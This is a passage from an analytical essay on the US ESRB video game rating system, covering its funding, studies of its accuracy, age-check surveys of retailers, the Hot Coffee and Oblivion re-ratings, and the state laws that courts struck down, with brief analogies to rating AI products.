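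The RSAC rated games until 1999, and its end left the ESRB without a competitor. This does not prove that panels are better than questionnaires, because the console makers backed the ESRB, while the RSAC had to persuade companies that were free to ignore it, and many did. The ESRB later adopted its own questionnaire for download-only games, when there were too many for a panel to watch. Still, the senators trusted the panel more from the start, and a rating system designed to keep legislators from intervening needs their trust.

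### Who runs the ESRB and who pays for it

The ESRB is a non-profit organisation with close ties to the industry. The trade association that founded it also approached Vance about running it. ESRB's *Entertainment Software Rating Board Names Ratings Veteran Orit Michiel as President* (2026), which the association distributed, announced that Michiel would succeed Vance on 2 November 2026. Michiel is the third president in the organisation's history. According to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *ESRB 迎新總裁 前 Netflix 與 MPA 主管 Orit Michiel 接任*, she spent thirteen years at the Motion Picture Association, where she chaired the film ratings appeals board, and eight as a content policy director at Netflix. She knows ratings well and comes from elsewhere in the entertainment industry, not from games. The report also quotes praise for her from Strauss Zelnick, chief executive of the game publisher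 Take-Two.

Publishers pay the ESRB to rate their boxed games. An old fee schedule on Retro CDN's wiki page *Entertainment Software Rating Board* lists $800 for games that cost less than $250,000 to develop and $4,000 for the rest. By 2017 the ESRB did not disclose its fees. A press report quoted in MetaFilter's *They just made it harder for us smaller publishers,* put the standard price above $10,000.

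That year the ESRB introduced a discounted fee of $3,000 for boxed versions of games that had cost less than $1 million to develop and already had a digital rating. But at the same time, Sony began requiring a full rating for every boxed game, including small runs sold only online. Kotaku's *New Rating Requirement Makes Life Harder For Smaller Game Publishers* reports that one company cancelled its disc version of the shooter Ruiner because the rating would have raised production costs by 35 percent. Another publisher complained that the ESRB "seems to have a monopoly". A third, iam8bit, supported the rule because ratings helped parents at the conventions where it sold games.

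An organisation that depends on fees from the companies it rates has a reason to please them, especially when they can switch to a more lenient rater. In the 1990s, computer game publishers had this choice but console publishers did not. The ESRB's monopoly, which small publishers dislike, therefore makes it more independent of any one customer, because a publisher unhappy with a Mature rating cannot go elsewhere for a Teen rating.

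Publishers as a group would still benefit from mild ratings, as long as parents and politicians went on trusting them. The ESRB answers that its raters have no ties to the industry, that it punishes publishers who conceal content, and that parents agree with its ratings. It can point to its treatment of Oblivion, and its more drastic treatment of Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas, as proof that it will act against best-selling games. Those cases are good evidence that it will confront a publisher in a public scandal, but weaker evidence about how it handles the hundreds of ordinary games that nobody outside the ESRB examines closely.

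### Independent tests of accuracy

Kimberly Thompson and Kevin Haninger of the Harvard School of Public Health played samples of ordinary rated games, recorded the content and compared it with the labels. They began with games rated suitable for everyone, in *Violence in E-rated video games* (2001). Thompson later told Congress that 64 percent of E-rated games contained violence, according to a summary by the Women's Congressional Policy Institute. This figure sounds worse than it is, because the Everyone category openly allows a little cartoon, fantasy or mild violence.

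The study of Teen games was a better test of the labels. Haninger and Thompson (2004), in *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, listed all 396 Teen titles released on the major consoles in the United States by April 2001. They drew a random sample of 80 titles, containing 81 games, and played each for at least an hour. In 39 games, or 48 percent, they found content that they thought could warrant a descriptor but for which the ESRB had assigned none.

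| Content | Games in which the researchers saw it | Those with a matching descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 79 | 77 (97%) |
| Blood | 34 | 22 (65%) |
| Sexual themes | 22 | 16 (73%) |
| Profanity | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| Alcohol, tobacco or other drugs | 12 | 1 (8%) |

The study calculates its match percentages from all 81 games. For each type of content, the table instead counts only the games in which the researchers saw it, which is a fairer measure of how often the ESRB labelled it. By this measure, the labels were excellent on violence, mediocre on blood and profanity, and almost useless on alcohol, tobacco and drugs.

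In seven games, the ESRB had assigned a descriptor for content that the researchers did not see in an hour of play. A publisher's video can evidently show content that a short test misses, and the researchers probably missed some unlabelled content too.

The 2006 study covered about 37 games, a random quarter of the 147 games rated Mature for the consoles of the time. The Harvard Gazette (2006) reported that 81 percent of them had content not noted on the box.

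Vance answered the same day in *Statement by ESRB President Patricia E. Vance* (2006). She pointed out that, by the study's own count, 97 percent of the games with violence had a descriptor for it. She objected mainly that the researchers had used their own criteria and treated descriptors as a full list of a game's content, which the ESRB had never promised. In her testimony two months later, she added that the researchers had classified 62 percent of the play in Pac-Man as violent. She also noted that they had never said in their studies that the age categories were wrong.

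Pac-Man supports her argument very well, since few parents would want a violence warning on it. Her point about context also works fairly well for Mature games, where the category definition already covers sex, gore and strong language. It works less well for alcohol and drugs, which no category definition mentions, so a parent who cares about them can learn of them only from a descriptor. Descriptors exist partly for parents who object to one kind of content and not another, and these parents are the most affected when a descriptor is left out.

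The ESRB prefers to judge its accuracy by asking parents. It hired the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates to show parents in ten parts of the country clips from randomly chosen games. The parents suggested a rating and then heard the actual one. In 2005 they called the actual rating "about right" in 82 percent of cases and "too strict" in another 5 percent. This is decent evidence that the categories match public opinion, although people may be inclined to agree with an official rating. The survey cannot show whether labels omit content, because the parents saw only clips.

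Another critic, the National Institute on Media and the Family, gave the ESRB an F for accuracy. The ESRB gave the institute an F in return, in subjects including "working well with others," according to GamesIndustry.biz's *ESRB responds to NIMF report card*. Vance also replied, more seriously, that the institute's own age recommendations were overwhelmingly similar to the ESRB's.

Thompson wanted the ESRB to play every game before rating it. Vance called this impractical because games are long, often arrive unfinished and would require expert players. If three raters each spent fifty hours on every game, rating 1,000 games a year would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 people working full-time. Even then, the raters might miss something that the publisher could have disclosed.

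Her objection is a convincing reason not to play every game to the end, but raters could play part of a game and still watch the video. People at Germany's rating body, the USK, do play the games they rate, as a reader noted in a comment on *The Ratings Game, Part 3*. Even a short session can be useful. Haninger and Thompson needed only about an hour per game to find what they considered missing descriptors in nearly half their sample.

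## Enforcement by shops and console makers

The ESRB cannot stop anyone from selling a game, but its ratings bind nearly everyone in the business because console makers and shops act on them. Console makers decide which games run on their machines, and they insisted on ratings almost from the start. Shops decide what to stock and whom to sell it to, but for years most sold Mature games to children.

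### The console licence

Console makers will not license an unrated game for their machines. Sony adopted this rule in the mid-1990s, when the company was new to the console business and the ESRB was still competing with the questionnaire system for computer games. Riley Russell, who had moved from Sega to Sony, told Harris it was "touch-and-go for a while" which system would win. Sony chose the ESRB because the computer game makers would accept only self-rating. Russell believed Sony was the first to require a rating, perhaps only days or weeks ahead of Sega.

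Sony had a commercial motive for requiring ratings, as well as a sense of responsibility. Its Betamax video format had lost to VHS, which Russell thinks was probably because VHS had pornography. Sony concluded that a machine should carry as wide a range of content as possible, and ratings let it offer games for adults while still reassuring families. The PlayStation then became the console that publishers most wanted to be on, so Sony's rating requirement reached most of the industry.

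The rule takes little work to enforce and is hard to evade, because the console maker applies it once, before release, and a publisher can't release an unrated game on the console.

### What shops did with the ratings

Stocking only rated games was also easy for shops, because nearly every console game has a rating. Walmart promised to do so in 1994, and Game Developer notes that most shops refuse unrated games. The big chains also refuse Adults Only games, which costs them little because very few console games get that rating.

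Checking a buyer's age is harder. The shop loses a sale whenever it turns a child away, and it has to train thousands of clerks to do so. The console licence doesn't help, because it binds the publisher and not the clerk.

After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began testing how often businesses sold restricted entertainment to children. In 2000 it sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into 380 shops to buy a game rated Mature, and 85 percent succeeded. Four chains had already told the ESRB they would restrict such sales, but children bought the game in 64 of the 79 shops tested at those chains, or 81 percent, so the promise had made almost no difference. The Entertainment Merchants Association, a retailers' trade body, recalled in its *FTC Survey* that the industry was "unpleasantly surprised".

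### The undercover purchases, 2000 to 2012

The table covers eight of these surveys and gives the percentage of children who managed to buy each product. An R rating means nobody under 17 may see the film in a cinema without a parent or guardian. The FTC did not test DVDs in the first two surveys.

| Survey | Mature game | R-rated film, cinema | R-rated film, DVD | CD with explicit-content label |
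|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 46 | – | 85 |
| 2001 | 78 | 48 | – | 90 |
| 2003 | 69 | 36 | 81 | 83 |
| 2006 | 42 | 39 | 71 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | 47 | 56 |
| 2009 | 20 | 28 | 54 | 72 |
| 2010–11 | 13 | 33 | 38 | 64 |
| 2012 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 47 |

The appendix to the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) describes the method. A contractor recruited the children, and their parents drove them to the shop but stayed out of the transaction. Each child asked for a well-known title such as Halo 3 or Grand Theft Auto IV. The family then sent in a receipt and completed a questionnaire.

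The children tried to buy games in 253 shops in 2008, 250 in 2009 and 278 in 2010–11. The 2003 survey covered 899 shops and cinemas across all products, according to the FTC's *Results of Nationwide Undercover Survey Released* (2003). With 250 attempts, a result of 20 percent has a margin of error of about five points either way. That is enough to show the overall trend, but not to rank the chains. Toys "R" Us seemed to do badly in 2009, selling to 44 percent of the children, but that was only eight sales in 18 attempts.

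One of the biggest improvements, the fall from 42 to 20 percent in the share of children who were sold games, is partly due to a change in method. Until 2008 the children went to the nearest shop, which might be a small local one. From 2008 the FTC divided the attempts among the big chains by market share, and the chains were stricter. In the 2006 survey, national chains sold to 38 percent of the children and other shops to 63 percent. A separate FTC survey of 406 game shops in the winter of 2005–06 found similar rates of 35 percent for national chains and 63 percent for local or regional shops, with 42 percent overall. Among national chains alone, the fall was from 38 to 20 percent, about four-fifths as large. That is still a real improvement, but the surveys provide no data on small shops after 2006.

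The surveys also recorded how often clerks asked the child's age. Clerks asked 15 percent of the children in 2000 and 80 percent in 2009, and they refused to sell to the same percentages. In the years between, the two figures were never more than about seven points apart. Clerks who asked seem to have nearly always refused, so a shop that wanted to enforce the rating mainly had to get its clerks to ask. By 2009, seven of the eight big game sellers that the FTC examined had tills that prompted cashiers to request photo identification whenever they scanned a Mature game.

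None of this measures how many children play Mature games. Parents buy most games for their children, and many don't mind the rating. In the FTC's surveys of children, 24 percent named a Mature game among their favourites in 2000 and 23 percent did in 2006, although sales to unaccompanied children had halved over that period. The later survey included younger children, which may hide some increase. Better enforcement in shops gave parents more say over who bought Mature games, but it had not made the games noticeably less popular with children.

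The figures are also old. In 2026 the ESRB still states on its website that shops turn away 87 percent of children, a result from the last two surveys.

### Why the shops changed

Bad publicity from the FTC achieved little by itself. The FTC (2001) praised film and game companies for improving their advertising but complained that retailers "have made few changes since the first survey". In October 2003 it reported that children could still buy Mature-rated games in 69 percent of attempts.

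Two months later, chains with about 85 percent of American game sales agreed to have identification checks for Mature games in place by the 2004 holiday season. The announcement, reproduced in *Retailers Unite to Enforce Ratings* (Bloodworth, 2003), made the checks a condition of membership in the retailers' trade association. It also quoted Senator Lieberman as saying he had been "pushing the retailers" to do this.

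The retailers soon used the commitment politically. In December 2004 they cited it in response to a proposed Illinois law (Cole 2004, *IEMA Comments on Government Meddling*). When a campaign group graded the industry on Capitol Hill, the retailers replied that their efforts over the previous eleven months deserved nothing less than an A (GamesIndustry.biz, *Reaction statement to the annual video game report card results*). That grade was generous, since children could still buy a Mature game in 42 percent of attempts a year later.

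The ESRB then added regular checks, which the earlier promises had lacked. In June 2006 the ESRB (2006) announced that chains with about 80 percent of sales had agreed to two undercover audits a year. The chains would also train their staff and let parents return or exchange a game that a shop had sold to a child against its own policy. The ESRB found 76 percent compliance in November 2007, and the FTC found 80 percent a few months later. The similar results give some reassurance about both the audits and the FTC's surveys, though Kotaku reported that the ESRB used the same contractor as the FTC.

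In Axios' *Video game ratings chief reflects on her wild, 20-year ride*, Patricia Vance called the early FTC results "a pretty strong wake-up call to the industry". The article credits the ESRB's push on retailers for the turnaround. Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games* reports that the retailers' association credited the industry's own investment. The ESRB and the association both had an interest in crediting the industry's efforts, but the comparison with films and music gives this explanation some support.

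The FTC tested many of the same chains on games, DVDs and CDs and published the results by name. The chains did not improve about equally on all three, as they should have if the FTC's publicity or their general concern for their reputation had been enough. The FTC (2008) found that Best Buy refused 80 percent of the children who tried to buy a Mature game but only 38 percent of those who tried to buy an R-rated DVD. The FTC also reported that in 2012 Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy a game but sold an R-rated DVD to 51 percent.

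Every big game seller had a policy against selling Mature games to children, and most had joined the ESRB's audits, while in 2009 only three of seven big DVD sellers had any such policy for R-rated or unrated films. The advisory label on music does not specify an age. Legislators were also much more interested in games than in DVDs. The Los Angeles Times' *Survey*, a Reuters report from 2006, noted that the improvement came as many state and federal lawmakers were pushing to ban sales of violent games to minors, and some of those laws would have fined shops.

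The two influences can't be completely separated, since three senators stood beside the ESRB when it announced the audits. Legislators and the FTC's figures most likely frightened retailers into making commitments, and till prompts and audits then made those commitments work. Shops had little reason to give up sales without political pressure, and they might have repeated the empty promises of 2000 if nobody had audited them.

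The pressure mostly disappeared in 2011, when the Supreme Court ruled that states could not ban such sales, but enforcement continued. The FTC's result was the same in 2012 as in the previous survey, and *UPDATE Fall 2019* (Jay, 2019) reported that the ESRB's audit that autumn found 86 percent compliance. The ESRB was auditing its own scheme, and the audit covered only the five retailers that were then members. Still, the figure suggests that shops have little reason to remove the prompts once they are in their tills.

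### Manhunt 2 and the Adults Only rating

The minimum ages for Adults Only and Mature games differ by just one year, 18 instead of 17, but the two ratings have very different commercial consequences. Rockstar Games discovered this in June 2007, when the ESRB rated its horror game Manhunt 2 Adults Only.

Rockstar had made *Manhunt 2* for two Sony consoles and Nintendo's Wii. Both companies banned Adults Only games from their consoles, and Microsoft confirmed that it did too, according to GameSpot's *Sony, Nintendo forbid AO-rated Manhunt 2*. The major retail chains would not have sold the game anyway, according to MTV News' *Rockstar Games' 'Manhunt 2' Slapped With 'Adults Only' Rating*. Rockstar had not planned a computer version, so TechPowerUp called the game "essentially homeless". Only 23 other games had the rating, most of them pornographic, according to Mokey in *Manhunt 2 release delayed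 due to ratings*.

The ESRB normally waits 30 days before it makes a rating public, so that the publisher can resubmit the game or appeal. Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two, suspended the July release of *Manhunt 2*, and Rockstar submitted a modified version. The ESRB rated it Mature, and in August Rockstar announced a 31 October release, as Pure Nintendo's *Manhunt 2 Receives “M” Rating* (2007) reported.

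In a statement quoted in GameSpot's *Manhunt 2 receives AO rating*, Take-Two objected that ratings exist to help people make informed choices "and not to limit them". This simple argument against private censorship has some force. Rockstar had made the game for adults. The three companies that controlled the console market all had the same rule, so an adult who wanted the original version could not buy it for any console, although no American court or legislature had forbidden it. The ban was also not an entirely private decision, because the senators' threats had helped to create the rating system.

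The policy of refusing Adults Only games can fairly be called "private censorship" in its effect, although the console makers and shops impose it and the ESRB only assigns the label that triggers it. Defenders usually reply that Nintendo may choose what it sells, as a bookshop may, and that the First Amendment restrains the government and not companies. Rockstar was also free to make a computer version. This answers the legal complaint well enough, but it is a weaker answer to adults who want to buy these games, especially since the console makers had a milder option. By 2009 a parent could set a passcode on any of the three main consoles to block games above a chosen rating, which would keep an Adults Only game from children without keeping it from everyone else.

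Campaigners for children made the opposite complaint, with Common Sense Media (2007) criticising the ESRB for lowering the rating to Mature "without providing any rationale for the change". Both sides had reason to want an explanation, because the choice between Mature and Adults Only determines whether a game can be sold on consoles. The ESRB began publishing its rating summaries the following year, after the FTC urged it to find out why some parents wanted more information.

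### The advertising rules

The game industry also has rules on how publishers may advertise rated games. In 1995, its trade association adopted a code that forbade members to advertise games to children younger than the rating allowed. Publishers widely ignored it for the first five years. The FTC collected marketing documents for 118 violent games rated Mature and concluded in 2000 that publishers had marketed 83 of them to children under 17. One company wrote in its plan that the audience was males aged 17 to 34 because of the rating, but that the true target started at age 12.

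The ESRB set up an Advertising Review Council in 2000 and gave itself the power to punish violations of its advertising rules with penalty points, fines and orders to correct an advertisement. According to the ESRB, publishers of boxed games accept these rules by contract when they get a rating. A console game needs a rating, so its publisher cannot avoid the contract. The console licence therefore indirectly enforces the advertising rules.

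An advertisement must show the game's rating. Publishers may not advertise a Mature game on a website where at least 45 percent of the audience is under 17. On television they may advertise one on any programme between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., regardless of the audience's age. These limits are loose, since a website can carry the advertisements even if 40 percent of its visitors are under 17. In 2007 the FTC suggested that the ESRB was not adequately enforcing even this standard.

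Compliance had improved by the FTC's 2009 report, which called the game industry's code the strongest of the three it studied. The ESRB had issued several hundred citations in two and a half years, about 80 percent of them for technical faults. The film industry still had no rule against advertising R-rated films to teenagers, and the music industry had none for explicit recordings. But the game code still allowed Halo 3, a game rated Mature, to be promoted with Burger King, Mountain Dew and 7-Eleven's frozen drinks. The FTC did not think these promotions were directed at younger children but expected them to appeal to many teenagers under 17.

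### Computer games and phones

Computer games never needed a console licence, but a publisher that sold them in boxes still had to satisfy the shops. Downloads removed this constraint. Steam, Valve's online shop for computer games, does not require an ESRB rating. Axios names Valve and Apple as the conspicuous holdouts from the ESRB's rating system for downloads. A publisher that sells an unrated game only on Steam does not sign the contract containing the advertising rules.

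Valve could require ratings, as Sony does. Computer games remained outside the rating system because Valve, the company best placed to enforce it, chose not to. App stores and cloud providers would face the same choice if anyone asked them to enforce ratings for AI.

Age checks were also weaker online, even at retailers that were strict in their shops. In 2009 the FTC looked at six retailers' websites and found that all six let customers buy a Mature game with a gift card, which a child could get for cash. Three asked buyers to confirm they were old enough, but nothing prevented a child from lying.

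The number of phone games grew too quickly for the ESRB's panels to rate them all. In November 2009, Apple's store offered more than 100,000 apps, and games were the most popular kind, but the ESRB's website listed only 75 rated phone games. AT&T, Sprint and Verizon sold phone games with no rating information, and some phone games on sale were versions of console games the ESRB had rated Mature. Apple had introduced its own age ratings, from 4+ to 17+. The FTC welcomed them but warned that parents who knew the ESRB's labels might find competing systems confusing.

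## The hidden scenes in Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas

Shops and console makers enforce whatever rating the ESRB assigns, including a wrong one. Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas, a crime game from Rockstar Games, was the best-selling game in the United States in 2004. Shops sold it as a Mature game for nine months while its discs contained a playable sex scene that no ESRB rater had seen. People usually call the case Hot Coffee, after the program that unlocked the scene.

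### What was on the disc

Rockstar and its parent company, Take-Two, submitted the PlayStation 2 version to the ESRB in September 2004. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006), their submission left out the interactive sex scene, which Rockstar had built and then disabled, and a set of nude "skins", the image files that cover a character's body. Players could not reach either by playing the game normally.

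The ESRB rated the game Mature on 23 September, and the companies accepted the rating the same day, according to the FTC's complaint (2006). The content descriptors already included "Strong Sexual Content". In January 2005 the companies asked the ESRB to reissue the rating for the PC and Xbox versions, which contained the same hidden material and went on sale on 7 June.

Two days later, players posted the Hot Coffee program online. Rockstar had disabled the scene with a "censor flag" in the game's code, and the program changed this setting from 1 to 0. The FTC explained this in written testimony included in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Violent and Explicit Video Games* (2006), the record of a hearing on the case. A later version of the program put the nude skins on several female characters. Console players eventually reached the scene too, using cheat codes and add-on devices.

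The companies had probably not broken any clear rule. The FTC found that the ESRB's published rules did not then require publishers to disclose unused skins or content that players could reach only by modifying the code. Still, anyone at Rockstar who remembered the scene should have realised that raters would want to know about it.

### Rockstar's explanation

Rockstar first blamed hackers. In a statement reproduced by Worthplaying, it said that "a determined group of hackers" had gone to significant trouble to alter scenes in the game, and that it remained confident the Mature rating was correct. This was badly misleading because, although hackers had altered the game, Rockstar had made the scene itself.

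Patrick Wildenborg, who wrote the program, said the material was already in the game but completely inaccessible without a modification. BetaNews' *Game Maker* reported that people who had watched the scene thought it looked professionally made. Journalists at GameSpot then used cheat codes to unlock the scene on a PlayStation 2 copy bought in October 2004. As GameSpot's *San Andreas rated AO, Take-Two suspends production* pointed out, nobody can rewrite a console disc and cheat codes cannot add content, so the scene must have been there from the start.

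Even after the ESRB confirmed this, Take-Two (2005) attributed the new rating to an "unauthorized third party modification". A company spokesman reportedly told the Los Angeles Times that the disc contained sexual content and that unused material often stayed in finished games. Rockstar said the newspaper had misquoted him. In a later statement quoted by HEXUS, the companies expressed regret and promised to change how they edited their games.

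The FTC did not allege that anyone meant to deceive the ESRB, and noted that the scene was crude and buggy, which suggested that Rockstar had abandoned it before finishing it. Manhattan's district attorney later sought documents about what Take-Two's officers and directors had known, according to Kushner in *The Road to Ruin*. Representative Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican, wrote in a prepared statement to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that he could not imagine how a good company could make an honest mistake of that kind. Carelessness still seems more likely than deceit, since a scene that nobody could reach would not have sold any copies.

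### From Mature to Adults Only

The ESRB opened an investigation on 8 July 2005, after outsiders complained. The National Institute on Media and the Family, a campaign group that graded the industry every year, had warned parents on 7 July. Leland Yee, a California assemblyman, attacked the ESRB the same week, according to GameSpot's *ESRB investigating San Andreas sex minigames* (2005).

On 20 July the ESRB (2005) announced that sexually explicit material existed "in a fully rendered, unmodified form" on the discs of all three versions. It revoked the Mature rating, and the companies agreed not to contest an Adults Only rating with an added descriptor for nudity.

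Vance later told Congress that the ESRB had dealt with the whole affair in 30 days. The formal investigation took only 12 days, but it began a month after the program appeared online and nine months after the game first went on sale.

Rockstar had to tell shops to stop selling the game immediately. The shops could then put Adults Only stickers on their copies or exchange them for a new version without the scene, which would keep the Mature rating. Most shops did not want an Adults Only game. A Wal-Mart executive told the House hearing that the chain had stopped all sales within minutes of the ESRB contacting it. Rockstar also released a patch that disabled Hot Coffee on PCs, and the new Mature version came out in September.

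Take-Two lost money because shops refused to sell an Adults Only game. The company set aside about $32.6 million for returned games and later put the cost of returns at $24.5 million. The $24.5 million was about 2 percent of that financial year's net sales, which GamesIndustry.biz's *Take-Two financial results fail to meet expectations* reported as $1.2 billion. The ESRB's announcement mentioned no fine, although GameSpot wrote that most industry watchers had expected a large one from the ESRB or the government.

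### The settlement and the calls for new law

Five days after the re-rating, the House of Representatives voted 355 to 21 for an FTC investigation, as Game Developer reported. The FTC reviewed tens of thousands of documents and questioned company officials. It announced a settlement in June 2006, almost a year after the ESRB had re-rated the game.

The FTC said the companies had advertised the game deceptively, because they told buyers that the ESRB had rated it Mature but not that the disc held unrated content that could change the rating. No law had required Rockstar to get a rating, but once it advertised one, the ordinary law against deceiving consumers applied. The FTC told Congress that companies had a duty to the public not to misrepresent such content, regardless of any duty to the ESRB.

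The settlement required the companies to disclose, on the box and in advertisements, any content relevant to a game's rating, unless they had already disclosed it to the rating body. They also had to set up a system for reviewing everything in a game before submitting it for rating. The FTC said future violations could cost up to $11,000 each. The companies paid no penalty for San Andreas, because the FTC had no legal power to impose one for a first offence of this kind.

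This angered Upton, who had sponsored the House resolution. He told the June 2006 hearing that he would have liked fines in the millions and wanted to consider legislation if the FTC lacked the power. Joe Barton, who chaired the full committee, also offered to support a new law if one was needed.

Representative Jim Matheson of Utah had already introduced a bill to make shops check identification before selling Mature or Adults Only games. Congress did not pass it. The bill would not have addressed hidden content, because a shop that checked every buyer's age would still have sold San Andreas with the wrong label.

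### The disclosure rule and the million-dollar fine

The ESRB changed its rules on the day it revoked the rating. Publishers now had to disclose or remove any relevant content on the finished disc, even if they never meant players to reach it.

Vance told the House that no rating system could have found the scene before release. She was right that raters could not have found it by playing the game, but Rockstar might have looked if asked directly about disabled content. With its new rule, the ESRB in effect began asking that question.

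The ESRB also had two former federal prosecutors, Eric Holder and Joseph diGenova, review its penalties. The review created a new offence of "egregious" failure to disclose, with a fine of up to $1 million, according to *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance Before the U.S. Senate* (Vance, 2006). Vance testified in March 2006, but the FTC said in June that the higher fines were not yet in effect. The ESRB can also stop rating a publisher's games, which could be much worse than the fine for a console publisher because console makers will not license an unrated game.

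As of October 2022, the ESRB had never imposed the $1 million fine, and Axios reported that month that publishers had cooperated. The number of smaller fines is harder to establish. When asked in 2006 how many companies the ESRB had brought before its board, Vance guessed more than 100 cases a year, but she did not say how many involved fines or hidden content.

Nobody has paid the fine, perhaps because it is an excellent deterrent. The ESRB may also have missed serious concealment, or preferred not to call it egregious. Its testing after release makes deterrence more plausible, but the absence of fines cannot show which explanation is correct.

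### Oblivion and the limits of the rule

In May 2006, when the new rule was less than a year old, the ESRB moved Oblivion from Teen to Mature over undisclosed gore and a locked-out topless skin for female characters. The skin was in the PC version, and players could reach it only with an unauthorised tool. The ESRB (2006) said it had confirmed the gore and the skin through its own monitoring and play-testing after release.

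Bethesda accepted the new rating but denied hiding anything. According to Engadget's *Bethesda responds to Oblivion rating change* (2006), the company said it had submitted a 60-page document on the game's explicit content and that the game contained no nudity unless someone else modified it.

Much of the public argument was about the topless skin, but the gore mattered more because it made the game's original rating wrong even without the modification. The Xbox 360 version also became Mature, although its players could not access the skin. Bethesda planned a new PC version without the skin, which would lose the nudity descriptor but keep the Mature rating.

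Bethesda may well have believed its submission was complete. A publisher has to judge which scenes are the most extreme, and it can make an honest mistake.

The rule came up again in 2007 with Manhunt 2. Rockstar had blurred some of the killings to get a Mature rating, and hackers soon removed the blur. The ESRB (2007) kept the Mature rating because Rockstar had disclosed the content and the hackers had changed it, not just unlocked it.

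| | San Andreas | Oblivion | Manhunt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content at issue | Sex scene, nude skins | Gore, topless skin | Killings behind a blur effect |
| Visible in normal play | No | Gore only | Only with the blur |
| Disclosed to the ESRB | No | Not fully, according to the ESRB | Yes |
| Result | Mature to Adults Only | Teen to Mature | No change |

The rule therefore covers the content a publisher ships, but not modifications players make later. This limit is sensible because publishers cannot disclose modifications that do not exist yet. But parents who rely on the label may still be surprised by what their children can download.

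### Making disclosure worthwhile

A rating that relies on the maker's submission can be no more accurate than that submission. The same problem arises when a developer gives wrong answers for an automated rating, or when an AI company discloses safety evidence late. Outsiders have to be able to discover what a company left out, the rating body has to be able to correct the rating, and companies have to lose more from concealment than they gain.

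For a company that considers only money, concealment is a bad bet when

q × (L + F) > G

Here q is the chance of discovery, L is the business lost through a new rating, F is the fine, and G is the gain from concealment.

Suppose concealment would earn a publisher $5 million and has a 25 percent chance of discovery (both figures are invented). A $1 million fine alone has an expected cost of only $250,000. If returns after a new rating also cost the publisher $24.5 million, as they cost Take-Two for San Andreas, the expected cost rises to about $6.4 million, which is more than the gain. But if the chance of discovery were only 10 percent, the expected cost would fall to about $2.6 million, and concealment would be profitable again.

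Game publishers usually gain little from concealment, because they can cut a scene and sell the rest of the game. The penalty for a wrong rating also varies greatly. A move from Mature to Adults Only takes a game out of most shops, whereas Wal-Mart put Oblivion back on its shelves once new labels and till prompts were in place. The fine matters most in cases like Oblivion, where the new rating itself costs the publisher relatively little.

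The hidden scenes were easier to discover because players had the whole game on a disc. The PlayStation version had caused no scandal in eight months, but PC owners could inspect and change the game's files, and Hot Coffee appeared within two days of the PC release. The ESRB could then correct the label without proving that Rockstar had broken a rule or intended to deceive anyone, which helps explain why the ESRB finished much sooner than the FTC.

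## State laws on game sales and the Supreme Court

The ESRB could correct a wrong rating, but no law punished shops for ignoring its ratings. Legislators tried for years to change this. If they had succeeded, ratings and regulation would be as closely connected in the United States as they are in countries where the law enforces age limits. Court rulings, as well as the ESRB's design, kept the two separate.

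### The federal bills and the state laws

In December 2005, five months after the ESRB re-rated San Andreas, senators Hillary Clinton, Joe Lieberman and Evan Bayh introduced a bill to fine the managers of shops that sold restricted games to children, according to GameSpot's *Game-restriction bill submitted to congress*. The bill covered sales to anyone under 17 of games rated Mature or Adults Only, or still awaiting a rating, according to the summary in ProPublica's *Family Entertainment Protection Act*. A shop would have had a defence if the buyer had shown identification, Game Developer reported.

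Lieberman had settled for labels in 1994 but now wanted penalties. He still supported the voluntary system, and in 2006 he and Clinton helped the ESRB launch a radio and television campaign to make parents more aware of its ratings.

Another bill, from May 2006, would have gone further by making it illegal to ship or sell a game without an ESRB age rating on the box (ProPublica, *Video Games Ratings Enforcement Act*). This would have given an industry-run body legal power to keep games off the market. *To Play or Not to Play* (Holecko, 2023) describes a 2007 bill that would have had the FTC study whether the ESRB's system exposed children to too much sex and violence. Congress passed none of these bills.

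States and cities passed laws restricting children's access to violent video games, and courts blocked them. In a report for Congress, *Constitutionality of Proposals to Prohibit the Sale or Rental to Minors*, Cohen (2007) counted nine federal courts that had ruled on such laws, all against the government.

| Place | Year of ruling | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis | 2001 | Studies did not show that games cause violence |
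| St. Louis County | 2003 | No empirical support for psychological harm |
| Washington | 2004 | No link between violence against police in games and real attacks |
| Illinois | 2005 | No substantial evidence of aggression |
| Michigan | 2006 | Weak evidence, vague wording |
| Minnesota | 2006 | Weak evidence, reliance on ESRB ratings |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | Content-based restriction, vague wording (preliminary ruling) |
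| Louisiana | 2006 | No incitement to imminent violence, vague wording |
| California | 2007 | No showing that violent games alone injure children |

The governments also had to pay the industry's legal fees and expenses, which came to nearly $2 million by 2008, according to Technology Liberation Front's *True Cost of Video Game Censorship (continued)* (2008). The judge in the Minnesota case wrote that the legislators must have been aware of their law's constitutional flaws. They may have thought a popular law was worth voting for even if a court was likely to strike it down.

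### Strict scrutiny

The First Amendment protects games as speech, so a law that restricts them because of their content must pass a test called strict scrutiny. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest, meaning it addresses a real and serious problem. The law must also be narrowly drawn, so that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

American courts make an exception to free-speech protections for sexual material sold to minors. In Ginsberg v. New York (1968), the Supreme Court let a state ban the sale to minors of sexual magazines that adults could legally buy, without proof that the magazines were harmful. Several legislatures hoped judges would treat violence the same way, but the judges refused and asked for evidence of harm.

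Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the Indianapolis ruling, said the city's studies found that players felt more aggressive, but not that games had ever caused anyone to commit a violent act. He said the studies also did not show that the aggressive feelings came from the games' interactivity rather than their violent images.

A ban based on ESRB ratings would also have trouble meeting the requirement that it be narrowly drafted. Cohen pointed out that strong language alone can give a game a Mature rating, and that minors generally have a right to hear such language. A ban on selling all Mature games to minors would therefore cover some games that legislatures cannot legally keep from them.

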